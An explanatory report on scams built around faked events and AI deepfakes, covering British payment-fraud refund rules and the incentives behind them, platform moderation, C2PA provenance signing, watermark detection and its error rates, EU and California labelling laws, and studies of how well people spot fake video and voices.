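Banks and exchanges built most of their security to keep strangers out of accounts. Passwords, fingerprints and codes sent to a phone check that the customer is giving the instruction, which is still true when a scammer persuades the customer to approve a payment. Coinbase's customers had logged in themselves and, in the company's words, believed they had found "the opportunity of a lifetime".

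The older defences work against unauthorised fraud. In the first half of 2026, British payment firms prevented £810.5 million of it, about 70% of the amount attempted, and failed to prevent £343.5 million, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from fraud in which customers approved the payment, which British banks call authorised push payment fraud, rose 22% to £316 million. The average unauthorised case cost about £210, and the average approved payment case about £2,300.

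Since confirming the customer's identity doesn't help, the firm has to judge the recipient, the amount and the reason for the payment. Britain's main check on new recipients, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. It can expose a scammer who poses as a known company but collects through somebody else's account. The largest British banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering about 90% of transfers. Yet consumers lost £460 million in 2023 through payments they were tricked into approving, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study that Britain's payments regulator commissioned. A cryptocurrency exchange can't make the same check on a wallet, which has no registered name.

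Banks have also moved from general warnings to ones tailored to the type of scam, the size of the payment and the customer's risk. In the riskiest cases, specialist staff talk to the customer directly, which some in the industry call "breaking the spell". Coinbase uses an automated agent to do much the same job.

A delay removes the deadline that the scammer depends on. A giveaway stream lasts a few hours, so a customer who has to wait until the next day may find it gone, or see that Tesla's own website doesn't mention any giveaway. Delays should help less against fake meetings and fake lawyers, because the scammers have told the employee not to discuss the payment with anyone, and an employee who obeys will learn nothing during the wait.

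There is little evidence on how much each control achieves by itself. One British payment firm told Frontier Economics that its losses came in about 50% below its forecast, although its payments grew strongly. It had added machine-learning models, holds on higher-risk payments, closer monitoring of incoming money, clearer name-check messages and new warnings. Because it made these changes in one programme and compared the result with its own forecast, nobody can tell which worked.

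Firms that receive payments can look for mules, people whose accounts criminals use to collect and move stolen money. They can also freeze suspicious funds, but they need to act quickly. In Britain, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

### When a control is worth the cost

Every control costs money to run and annoys some honest customers. A firm that cares only about profit will adopt one when

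s × L > K + R

A firm gains from a fraud control when sL > K + R, where s is the share of the loss that the firm bears, L is the loss the control prevents, K is the cost of running it, and R is the revenue the firm gives up, for instance when honest customers abandon a delayed payment. The public gains, roughly, whenever L exceeds K + R. A firm with a small s will therefore turn down controls that would save more than they cost.

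Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to scams, and a new control would prevent £2 million of that. It costs £350,000 to run and loses the bank £150,000 in revenue. The bank will adopt the control only if it bears more than 25% of the loss. The table applies this test using Frontier Economics' figures on refunds in Britain. Before October 2024, members of a voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' losses and other firms 17%, excluding the bank TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Firms now refund 65% on average, and the table assumes that the sending and receiving firms split all of it equally, as the current rule requires.

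| Firm | Share of loss it bears | Saving from the control | Adopts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending firm outside the old code | 17% | £340,000 | No |
| Sending firm in the old code | 68% | £1,360,000 | Yes |
| Receiving firm before October 2024 | about 0% | about £0 | No |
| Sending or receiving firm now | 32.5% | £650,000 | Yes |
| Online platform where the scam began | 0% | £0 | No |

For members of the old code, the new rule roughly halved the share of the loss they bear when their own customers pay a scammer, because the receiving firm now pays the other half. It also gave them a new reason to look for criminals among their own account holders. This fits what the firms told Frontier Economics, which found the clearest effect in controls on incoming money. Firms outside the code were more likely to describe a sharp change.

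Coinbase adopted its control even though the British law that Frontier Economics uses as an example of loss sharing doesn't cover cryptocurrency payments. One explanation is that R can be negative. An exchange earns fees from customers who keep and trade cryptocurrency with it, and a customer who has lost $10,000 to a scammer has less to trade and may not come back. An exchange can also advertise its success, as Coinbase did.

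### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required British payment firms to refund eligible victims of approved-payment scams, normally within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse to refund a customer who wasn't cautious enough, unless a vulnerability made it harder for them to be cautious. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after objections from parts of the banking industry. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of refundable claims and over 95% of their value.

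Frontier Economics collected data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments on Faster Payments, Britain's main instant transfer system. In the first year of the rule, the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The rule added between £44 million and £56 million a year to firms' costs, so the measured net benefit was £17 million to £29 million a year.

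On those figures, firms did about as well as the incentive rule predicts. They bear roughly 65% of losses, so preventing £73 million in losses saved them about £47 million and saved customers the rest. The firms' saving is within the range of what they spent. Some of that spending was on claims handling and compliance, so the controls alone probably paid for themselves.

The benefit shrinks if the rule also pushed fraud elsewhere. Scams involving international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. That range includes a further £18 million of benefit, which assumes that scams victims had yet to report fell by the same proportion as the others. Frontier Economics still thinks the true effect was positive, because fraud would probably have grown without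 the rule. It couldn't estimate how much fraud, if any, moved to cryptocurrency.

It is also uncertain whether the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics partly relies on the biggest falls having come at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand. This would be expected if the rule gave firms an incentive to reduce fraud, but firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway, and some were catching up with better-protected rivals. The interviews are more convincing. One firm said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

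UK Finance's 22% rise in early 2026 seems to contradict all this. Timing is part of the explanation, because UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so some claims closed in early 2026 date from before the rule. UK Finance also includes international payments and losses by larger companies. But the delay can't explain everything, because the rise includes frauds that victims usually notice sooner, such as advance fee fraud, where cases more than doubled and losses rose 73% to £34 million. Frontier Economics' data stop in September 2025, so fraud may have grown since then.

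A common worry about refunds is that people will take less care. The regulator, the PSR (2026), sees no sign of this in the policy's first 18 months, but the evidence is weak because only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy.

### Fabricated events that the rule misses

The same regulator reports that firms refunded 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers. But the rule covered only about 301,500 of consumers' 438,300 claims, and claims over most fabricated events would fall outside it. The table shows who would bear the loss in Britain if firms refunded only what they had to.

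| Fraud | How the money moves | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fake giveaway livestream | Cryptocurrency, often bought through an exchange | The viewer |
| Fake site selling a match stream | Domestic bank transfer | The two payment firms, up to £85,000 |
| Fake meeting at a large company | Bank transfer | The company |
| Foreign betting site that keeps deposits | International payment | The customer |
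| Ghost game | Winnings paid by a bookmaker | The bookmaker |

The rule would not have covered a British viewer who lost money to the Tesla stream. It excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and it doesn't apply to the later transfer from the exchange to the scammer because that isn't a bank payment. British banks therefore owe nothing when scammers collect money in cryptocurrency, their preferred method. The rule also protects only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so Arup would have had no claim for the money it lost through a fake meeting, even if its employee had paid from London.

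Payment firms have a new reason to act only in the second row, and the sums there are small. Football fans who pay a fake streaming site lose perhaps the price of a match ticket. The firms may deduct up to £100 from the refund, so a fan who paid £20 could get nothing back, in which case s is again zero.

### What platforms gain and lose by acting

In the first half of 2026, 58% of British approved-payment cases started on online platforms and 16% on telephone networks, but each accounted for a third of the losses. The average loss was about £1,300 per case for platforms and £4,700 for telephone networks. Platforms host many small frauds, such as fake goods for sale. In its report on 2025, UK Finance put the platforms' share of cases at two thirds and accused technology companies of profiting from fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud*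 (2026). UK Finance represents the banks, which would gain if somebody else paid part of the refunds.

Advertising revenue gives a platform a direct reason to do nothing about scams. Suppose scammers spend £1 million on a platform's advertisements and take £10 million from the people who see them. If a control costing £500,000 removed half the advertisements, it would prevent £5 million of losses but also reduce the platform's sales by £500,000. A platform that bore none of the victims' losses would be £1 million worse off. It would save money by adopting the control only if it bore more than a fifth of those losses.

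Unlike scam advertisers, scammers who hijack a livestream usually don't pay the platform for their audience, so the platform loses little revenue by removing the stream. Its main risk is mistakenly removing a genuine broadcast when most people want to watch it, which is also when scammers prefer to strike. The platform plays a larger part in the fraud when it ranks a fake stream highly, as YouTube did when it put the fake Nvidia keynote at the top of its search results.

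The platform is also better placed than any exchange to stop a fake stream, because removing the stream protects every viewer, however they pay. If payments to the Tesla stream arrived evenly over two hours, taking it down after 30 minutes would have prevented three quarters of them at every exchange. Coinbase prevented a larger share, but only of its own customers' payments.

Moderation can fail even when the rules are clear, as in a case that reached Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. A Facebook video used an AI-altered likeness of the Brazilian former footballer Ronaldo Nazário and an imitation of his voice to promote an online game called Plinco. It showed the average pay of a teacher, a bus driver and a shop worker, and claimed that the game could earn players more. The link led to a different game. According to Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting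 Gambling* (2025), the company first left the video up, although its rules forbid impersonating a famous person to defraud people. It removed the video after a second review, and the Board overturned the original decision in May 2025.

Meta explained that it enforced this rule only "on escalation", after a case had been sent up for closer review, so an ordinary reviewer who saw the video would not have been expected to apply it. The Board told Meta to enforce the rule at scale and to give reviewers signs to look for, such as watermarks or a mismatch between sound and picture. Meta replied that a reviewer may need regional knowledge to tell whether somebody is a celebrity or whether a persona is fake. In August 2025 it was still assessing whether it could do what the Board asked, and was working on face-matching tools.

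Meta faces a real difficulty, because a reviewer in one country may not recognise a footballer from another. But the obstacle to face matching is its cost, K in the formula, and a company would have more reason to pay it if it bore some of the losses.

UK Finance wants Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to impose stronger duties on high-risk advertising platforms. It also wants online marketplaces to verify sellers, and it has proposed that technology and telephone companies contribute money to fraud prevention. A fixed contribution wouldn't give platforms more reason to remove scam advertisements, because they would pay the same either way. The contribution would have to rise with the losses from scams that begin on each platform, as a bank's refunds rise with its customers' losses.

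The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to find victims, according to its statement on the evaluation. It has published similar figures on banks since October 2023. Frontier Economics found that banks used these figures mainly to compare themselves with rivals, and that publication probably had little effect on customers' choice of bank or on banks' spending to prevent fraud. The refunds had much more influence. Unless the platforms also have to pay, the new figures may matter mainly as evidence for the banks' campaign.

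## Provenance records and watermarks

To remove a fake stream while people are still watching, a platform needs software that can distinguish it from a genuine one. Provenance records, which identify who vouched for a file, and watermarks, which identify the AI tool that made it, could both help, but neither can establish whether the event took place.

### Signing a file

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. In its specification's example, a camera that supports the standard first calculates a hash of a photograph, a number of fixed length that depends on every byte of the picture. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Hashes are typically 256 bits long, so two different pictures have about one chance in 10^77 of sharing one.

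The camera then writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They include the hash, a thumbnail, details of the camera, and when, where and how somebody made or changed the file. At least one must record whether the file is new or an edited version of an older one. A file that an AI model has just generated counts as new.

Next, the camera lists the assertions in a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to forge one. A certificate from an organisation that the checking software trusts confirms who owns the key, for example a particular broadcaster or camera maker. The camera embeds all of this in the picture file.

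A viewer's software checks the signature and the certificate, then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. The table shows the results of this check after different kinds of interference.

| What happened to the file | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid, naming the original signer |
| Somebody changed the picture | The hash doesn't match |
| Somebody changed the picture and the hash in the record | The signature fails |
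| Somebody changed the picture and signed it under their own name | Valid, naming the new signer |
| Somebody filmed a screen with a camera that signs | Valid, naming that camera |
| The record went missing | Nothing to check |

A fake can therefore carry a valid signature. If the operators of the Offxbeatz channel had signed the fake Nvidia keynote, the check would have confirmed that Offxbeatz signed it. That would still have been more useful than the channel's display name, "NVIDIA Live", because a scammer can rename a channel in seconds but would have to deceive the issuer to get a certificate in Nvidia's name.

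Signing also doesn't reveal that real people are staging a performance for real cameras. At Molipur, a signing camera would have produced accurate records of a cricket match between farm labourers. A signed record might have helped expose the "Uva Premier League", which was supposedly played in Sri Lanka, if it had included the location near Chandigarh where the organisers were filming. They would have had a strong reason to omit the location, but FanCode could have refused footage without one.

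Provenance records are more useful against old footage passed off as new. If the original broadcaster had signed the match that somebody relabelled as Manchester City against Juventus, and the record had survived, its date would have shown that the "highlights" were older than the game. But viewers depend on other people to sign footage and preserve the record. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes the system as opt-in, so a missing record usually means only that somebody along the way didn't take part.

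### Signing a live stream

A broadcaster can't wait until a match ends to sign the video, so it hashes and signs each segment of the stream separately. Online video already travels in short segments, typically one to ten seconds long according to Irdeto, which sells video security. A 90-minute match cut into two-second segments needs 2,700 signatures.

C2PA's standard allows two methods for recording the provenance of video sent in segments. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Manifest Box Validation* documents one in which every segment carries a complete record that also names the previous segment's record. Removing, inserting or reordering segments breaks the chain of records at that point. The Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation* covers a lighter method, in which the opening segment carries the full record and temporary keys, and each later segment carries only a small signature that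 the viewer's player checks against those keys.

The difference in size matters most on slow connections. Suppose a full record is 10 kilobytes and a small signature is half a kilobyte. A two-second segment of good-quality video, at 5 megabits a second, is 1,250 kilobytes, so the full record adds less than 1%. On a phone receiving 300 kilobits a second, the segment is only 75 kilobytes and the full record adds 13%, which could make the player switch to an even lower video quality. The small signature adds less than 1% in both cases.

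Haller has published a demonstration of the lighter method. Software monitors the folder where the video segments arrive, hashes each new one and attaches its signature, and the broadcaster can change the keys during a long stream. Haller points out that signing is not copy protection. A pirate could still copy a signed match and show it beside advertisements for an unlicensed bookmaker.

The hard part is getting the signatures to the viewer. YouTube converts an incoming stream into several sizes, which changes the data in every segment, so the broadcaster's hashes no longer match. YouTube would have to check the original signatures and then sign its own versions. Alternatively, the broadcaster could add a watermark that identifies the record, so that software could find the record even if conversion had removed it from the video. Engineers call this a soft binding, which, unlike a hash,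 does not require the data to match exactly.

News organisations are furthest along. In September 2026, Sony and Reuters presented a "near-live" system that keeps C2PA records attached to news video through editing, packaging and distribution (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). TAMS stores video in short pieces that editors can find by time. The partners called the system a world first, which suggests that signed footage was still rare on fast-moving stories. In November, two Reuters staff members were still arguing for shared standards (Priestley, 2026, *Why open standards 'can get everyone on the same journey'*).

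Japanese television can't yet carry provenance records in its broadcast signal, according to 小寺 (2026) in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*. 小寺 adds that people first hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but it is now mainly used to prove that footage is genuine, a problem that Ukraine's public broadcaster has faced during the war. SMPTE, which sets technical standards for film and television, recommended further work across the industry and possibly new standards (Priestley, 2026, *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity*).

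Even if every newsroom adopted provenance records, the records would not cover the events that scammers imitate most. Tesla, SpaceX and Nvidia run their own streams, so each company would have to sign them, and viewers would have to know to expect a signature. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, also argue that even with the technology, people still have to decide what to believe.

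### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, unlike a record attached to a file. In one old and simple technique, software generates a secret pattern that randomly assigns plus one or minus one to each of the 921,600 pixels in a 720p frame. It then brightens or darkens each pixel by one step out of 255 to match, a change too small for anyone to see.

A detector reads the mark by multiplying each pixel's difference from the average brightness by the pattern's value there, then adding up the results. In an unmarked frame, the positive and negative results mostly cancel out. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the remaining total is around 48,000 in either direction. The mark adds 921,600, about 19 times as much.

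When a frame is cropped to a tenth of its size, the mark still contributes about 92,000 to the detector's score, against a chance total of about 15,000. The detector can still find the mark if it can work out which part of the frame remains. Compression that removes nine tenths of the mark's strength across the whole frame does more damage. The mark contributes the same 92,000, but the chance total is 48,000, and about 3% of unmarked frames would score as high.

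SynthID, the watermark from Google DeepMind, uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One network makes the small changes and another detects them, and the developers train both to cope with altered copies. *SynthID-Image* (2025) covers the version for pictures. Google is also trying to get other companies to use its technology. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. A shared watermark would let a platform run one detector instead of one for every AI company.

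#### False alarms

A detector also has to avoid flagging genuine footage. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of marks for images, sound and video, distinguishes two ways of reading a mark. The first is a blind test, in which the detector gives its own verdict. For AudioSeal, an audio watermark, the researchers counted a clip as marked if at least 80% of its short slices of sound appeared marked. By that rule, a detector could miss a fake sports match in which a marked voice clone speaks 60% of the time and real crowd noise fills the rest.

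The second test compares the message in the file with the one the checker expects. An unmarked file should yield random bits, each with an even chance of matching. If the message is 64 bits long, the chance that 51 or more match by luck is just under one in a million. That is low enough for the benchmark, as long as no unmarked file in its trials has as many matches.

When only the blind test is available, the evidence comes from counting false alarms. The benchmark aimed for at most one per 1,000 files, but its trials used 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 video clips. At the 95% confidence level, a detector that raised no false alarms in these trials could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 46% for video, 8% for audio and 4% for images. Confirming a rate of at most one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 files with no false alarms.

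A platform needs a very low false-alarm rate because most of its streams are genuine. Suppose it checks a million streams, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector finds the 30% of fakes that carry a readable mark. With one false alarm per 1,000 genuine streams, the detector flags 300 fakes and 999 genuine streams, so about three in every four flagged streams are genuine. With one false alarm per million, it would flag about one genuine stream. The platform should therefore look more closely at streams flagged at the higher rate, but could automatically remove those flagged at the lower rate.

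Even a correct detection shows only that an AI tool was used on the file. An honest broadcaster might use generated graphics in a real programme, and Fameplay's AI football presenter is a lawful product.

#### How many fakes carry a mark

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings* deals with marks under controlled conditions. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) used images that people had posted on X. It ran 200 pictures from GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image generator, through OpenAI's own checking service, which found a SynthID mark in 36 of them (18%) and in none of the pictures made without AI.

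The figure is low mainly because of timing. Marked pictures began to appear among the posts on 25 April 2026, and the researchers explain that OpenAI was still introducing the watermark, so most of the sample never had one. A sample from later in the year should score higher. X may also have damaged some marks when it processed the uploads, but the test can't distinguish those pictures from ones that were never marked. In practice, a checker would have found no mark on four in five of these pictures from one of the largest AI companies.

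Watermarks in text are much weaker, but they matter for fraud because a false press release, like the ones about Emulex and Vinci, is only text. A text watermark nudges the model's choice among suitable words so that some appear slightly more often than they would by chance. A short release has few words, so it provides little evidence of a watermark.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three text watermarks, including an open-source toolkit's version of SynthID's method. The detector recognised only 20% of the texts that carried the SynthID mark and returned "uncertain" in 80% of cases. It also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, including a sentence used for typing practice. After paraphrasing, 58 of the 59 texts it had recognised no longer showed the mark. With the other two methods, every recognised text lost its mark.

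On these figures, if an editor thinks there is an even chance that AI wrote a press release and the detector then finds the watermark, the chance rises to 79%. But honest companies also use AI to write press releases, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the news is true. Comparing the release with the authorised distributor's copy, as the French regulator advised, would be a better check.

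### What a missing mark proves

A video without a watermark may still be fake. Suppose that 100 of 200 video streams are fake, that 30 of the fakes carry a readable watermark, and that no genuine stream does. The other 70 fakes would fool a viewer who took a missing watermark as proof that a stream is real. Since 170 streams are unmarked, the chance that an unmarked stream is fake is 41%.

The result hardly changes other starting estimates either. A 10% chance of fakery before the check falls to 7%, and a 90% chance falls to 86%.

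If fraudsters can't sign in a known broadcaster's name, a valid signature shows that the footage came from the broadcaster and not from a scammer posing as it, even if the broadcaster signs few of its programmes. The signature doesn't prove that the reporting is accurate. A missing signature is weak evidence of a fake if the broadcaster rarely signs its footage, but strong evidence if it nearly always does. For each case, the table assumes a 50% chance that the footage is fake before the signature is checked.

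| Share of fakes with a readable AI mark, or of the broadcaster's genuine footage with an intact signature | Chance of a fake if the AI mark is missing | Chance of a fake if the broadcaster's signature is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 45% | 55% |
| 30% | 41% | 59% |
| 60% | 29% | 71% |
| 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |

The two columns mirror each other, but the shares behind them depend on different people. A broadcaster that wants viewers' trust can try to sign everything and tell them to distrust anything unsigned. The share of fakes with an AI mark depends partly on the fraudster, who can choose a tool that adds none. A model that anyone can download and run adds a mark only if its developer included one and the user doesn't remove it. Even if every commercial service reliably marked all its output, the share of fraudulent videos with a mark could stay low.

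The same reasoning applies to using signatures against betting fraud. A data company that doubts its scout could ask for a stream signed by the federation responsible for the match. That would be strong evidence, but a federation that could sign a stream could also confirm the match by phone, which requires no setup. Signed footage would be more useful for prediction market contracts that settle on credible reporting, because newsrooms often have to judge videos from places where they can't call anyone.

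### Marking the scene itself

A broadcaster's signature covers only footage from the broadcaster's own cameras, not the clips that audience members film and post. Coded lighting can mark those clips through the venue's lamps, which flicker in a secret pattern too faint for people to notice. Every camera in the room records the flicker, and somebody who knows the pattern can later look for it in a clip.

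Like a watermark detector, this detector adds up weak evidence, but over time instead of across pixels. Suppose the lamps vary by 0.5% while the brightness of each frame varies by 2% for other reasons. The pattern can't be detected in a single frame. Over ten seconds at 24 frames a second, the match with the pattern is about four times as strong as chance typically produces, and over a minute it is more than nine times as strong.

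Coded lamps flicker in a pattern that shows up in video of the scene. If an editor cuts out part of a speech, the pattern jumps. If an AI model redraws the speaker's mouth, the new pixels may not flicker in step with the rest of the picture. The fake Musk speech of June 2024 began as footage of a real Tesla event, so coded lamps in that hall could have helped show where the footage was altered.

Coded lighting has narrow uses. Somebody must install the lamps before the event, and sunlight would overpower them at most afternoon football matches. Heavy compression can flatten the small changes in brightness, especially in clips copied several times. Footage of an entirely generated event lacks the pattern, but that exposes the fake only if the checker knows that the real venue used it. The check also happens afterwards, when the organiser could simply have announced that it never offered a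 giveaway. The method is more useful for disputes over what a real person said in a real room, where a denial alone might not convince anyone.

### Labelling laws in Europe and California

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI systems (providers) to put a machine-readable mark in the systems' output. It also requires anyone who uses such a system professionally (a deployer) to visibly label deepfakes. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

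The Act defines a deepfake more broadly than most people do. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the definition includes AI-made or altered content that resembles existing people, places or events, and "existing" includes things that could plausibly have existed. A realistic generated match between two invented clubs would therefore count as a deepfake, even if no famous person appeared in it.

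A visible label warns everyone, but the person who made the deepfake has to add it. A hidden mark doesn't depend on that person's honesty, but somebody has to look for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require providers to make a detection tool available, and treat "first exposure" as the moment when somebody decides to check. Most of the people who paid the flying-car scammers presumably never checked. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

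A platform could read the mark and warn its viewers, but the Act doesn't require it to. A platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer under the Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels but doesn't require it. Separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act still apply.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signatories promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, offer a way to detect them, and test both before releasing a system (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). In return, the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* promises signatories more predictable enforcement. It also commits the AI Office to reviewing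 the code at least every two years.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission, but only 103 had signed the part on marking. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. ByteDance, xAI and HeyGen, which all make AI video tools, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but have to prove compliance in another way.

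California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and the state rewrote it weeks later, on 30 September 2026, with Senate Bill 1000. The text on CalMatters (2026) requires any company with a publicly accessible generative AI system to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system generates, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must give the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The identifier could help police if the company keeps records linking it to an account.

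The old version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, while the new one has no minimum. The new version also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). If a company learns that a licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, the company must act within 72 hours, but it doesn't have to look for such changes.

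California goes further than the EU's Article 50 on platforms. From January 2027, an earlier amendment will require large platforms to detect provenance data in the content they distribute, according to CalMatters. Large platforms are those with more than two million monthly users. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of including a hidden disclosure. TechInformed, writing before the September rewrite, put the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. At one violation a day, a platform that ignored its duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a company of YouTube's size could easily afford. The total would be far higher if every unchecked video counted as a violation.

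### Whether the laws bind a fraudster

In principle, Article 50 binds many of the scammers in these cases. Someone who makes deepfakes for private purposes and posts them on social media isn't a deployer, but someone who regularly earns money from doing so is. The article also applies to people outside the EU if they post a deepfake on the open internet and foresee that Europeans will see it. The gang behind a series of fake Musk streams would therefore have to label the fake Musk as AI-generated.

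No gang will label its fake event as AI-generated, because the label would ruin the fraud. The threat of a fine adds little deterrence for people who already risk prison. Mark Jakob received 44 months in prison for the Emulex hoax without breaking any rule about AI. A labeling requirement could make it easier to prosecute someone whose intent to defraud is hard to prove, such as a channel owner who shows an invented ceremony for the advertising money and asks viewers for nothing.

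The duty to mark output has more practical effect because it falls on companies with something to lose. Whether it applies depends on how the fraudster makes the performance, as the table shows for Europe.

| Performance | Must the provider add a mark? |
|---|---|
| New video or a voice clone from a service sold in the EU | Yes |
| AI-altered face on an old recording, made with such a service | Yes |
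| Output of a model that the fraudster downloads and builds into their own software | Not the model's developer |
| Video game footage shown as a live match | No |
| Old recording shown as live | No |
| People playing on a real field | No |

Free, open-source AI systems must comply with the EU's duty to mark AI output, but the Commission's guidelines exclude makers who release only a component, such as a model for others to build on. Whoever turns the component into a finished system takes on the duty, and a fraudster who does this at home will ignore it. The guidelines also exempt a foreign company that doesn't sell its system in the EU if a customer's unauthorised use reaches Europe. Such a company could therefore leave a scammer's output unmarked without breaking the rule.

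Marking is also of limited use against fake meetings, even when the rules require it. The guidelines relax the marking rule for AI content generated in real time and not recorded, but only if marking isn't technically feasible and viewers know they are watching AI. An employee on a call with a fake finance chief doesn't know the video is AI, so the exemption wouldn't apply and the provider would have to mark it. But to find the mark, the employee would need to run a detection tool while talking to someone who appears to be the boss. An employee suspicious enough to do that could hang up and call the real executive's number.

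The marking laws may still make fraud slightly harder by pushing fraudsters towards downloaded models that add no mark. These models tend to produce less realistic video than commercial services, which would matter much more to someone faking a football match than to someone who needs only a single speaker on a stage.

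## Detection software and checks made outside the video

When a fraudster uses a downloaded model that adds no mark, a platform or viewer can judge the video only by its picture and sound. People do this poorly. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips each, half of them real and half made with the video models Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants identified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

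### What people can see and hear

Those clips showed everyday scenes, but a fake video of Musk or Huang only has to show one person talking. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on silent five-second clips of a single speaker. The volunteers correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the generated ones. They had spotted 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older deepfake collections.

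Volunteers spotted 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 47.5% of those from Veo 3.1, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, had made from the opening frame of a real video. Since they also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, the LTX clips were about as convincing as genuine footage. A fraudster who needs a few seconds of one speaker may therefore lose nothing by avoiding commercial services. Commercial services still do better with more complicated scenes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers caught 68.6% of downloadable models' clips of wars, disasters and similar events, but 52.9% of commercial models' clips.

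*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest study on voices. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements on genuine recordings and on speech generated by 138 systems. They spotted 71.2% of the fakes, slightly down from 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but recognised only 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Better fakes seem to have made people doubt real speech.

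Voice clones are harder to spot than synthetic speech in general. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners accepted a clone, made with technology from the company ElevenLabs, as the real person about 80% of the time. This task is closer than judging whether a single voice is real to what an employee does when someone who sounds like the finance chief calls. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that 50 British listeners judged clones human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time. In a repeat, the figures were 70% for clones and 72% for real voices.

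The last column of the table gives the chance that a recording is fake when a person says it is, assuming half of the recordings are fake.

| Test | People | Fakes spotted | Real recordings recognised | Chance that "fake" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker on video, 2026 | about 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 69% |
| Voices from 138 systems, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 66% |
| ElevenLabs clones, American speakers, 2025 | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% | 65% |
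| ElevenLabs clones, British listeners, 2025 | 50 | 42% | 62% | 53% |

Tests that imitate a scam call are rarer. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of 16 such calls to 22 listeners, who correctly told AI from human speakers 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The sample is small, and the human speakers read from scripts with the hesitations written in, which may have made them sound artificial.

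In every test except the one that compared two clips, the researchers asked participants directly whether each recording was real or fake. Somebody who opens a stream labelled "Tesla" gets no such prompt and probably does worse. Confidence doesn't help much either. Xue and colleagues' participants predicted their own scores well on average, but overestimated their rank against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident about individual clips were also more willing to share them.

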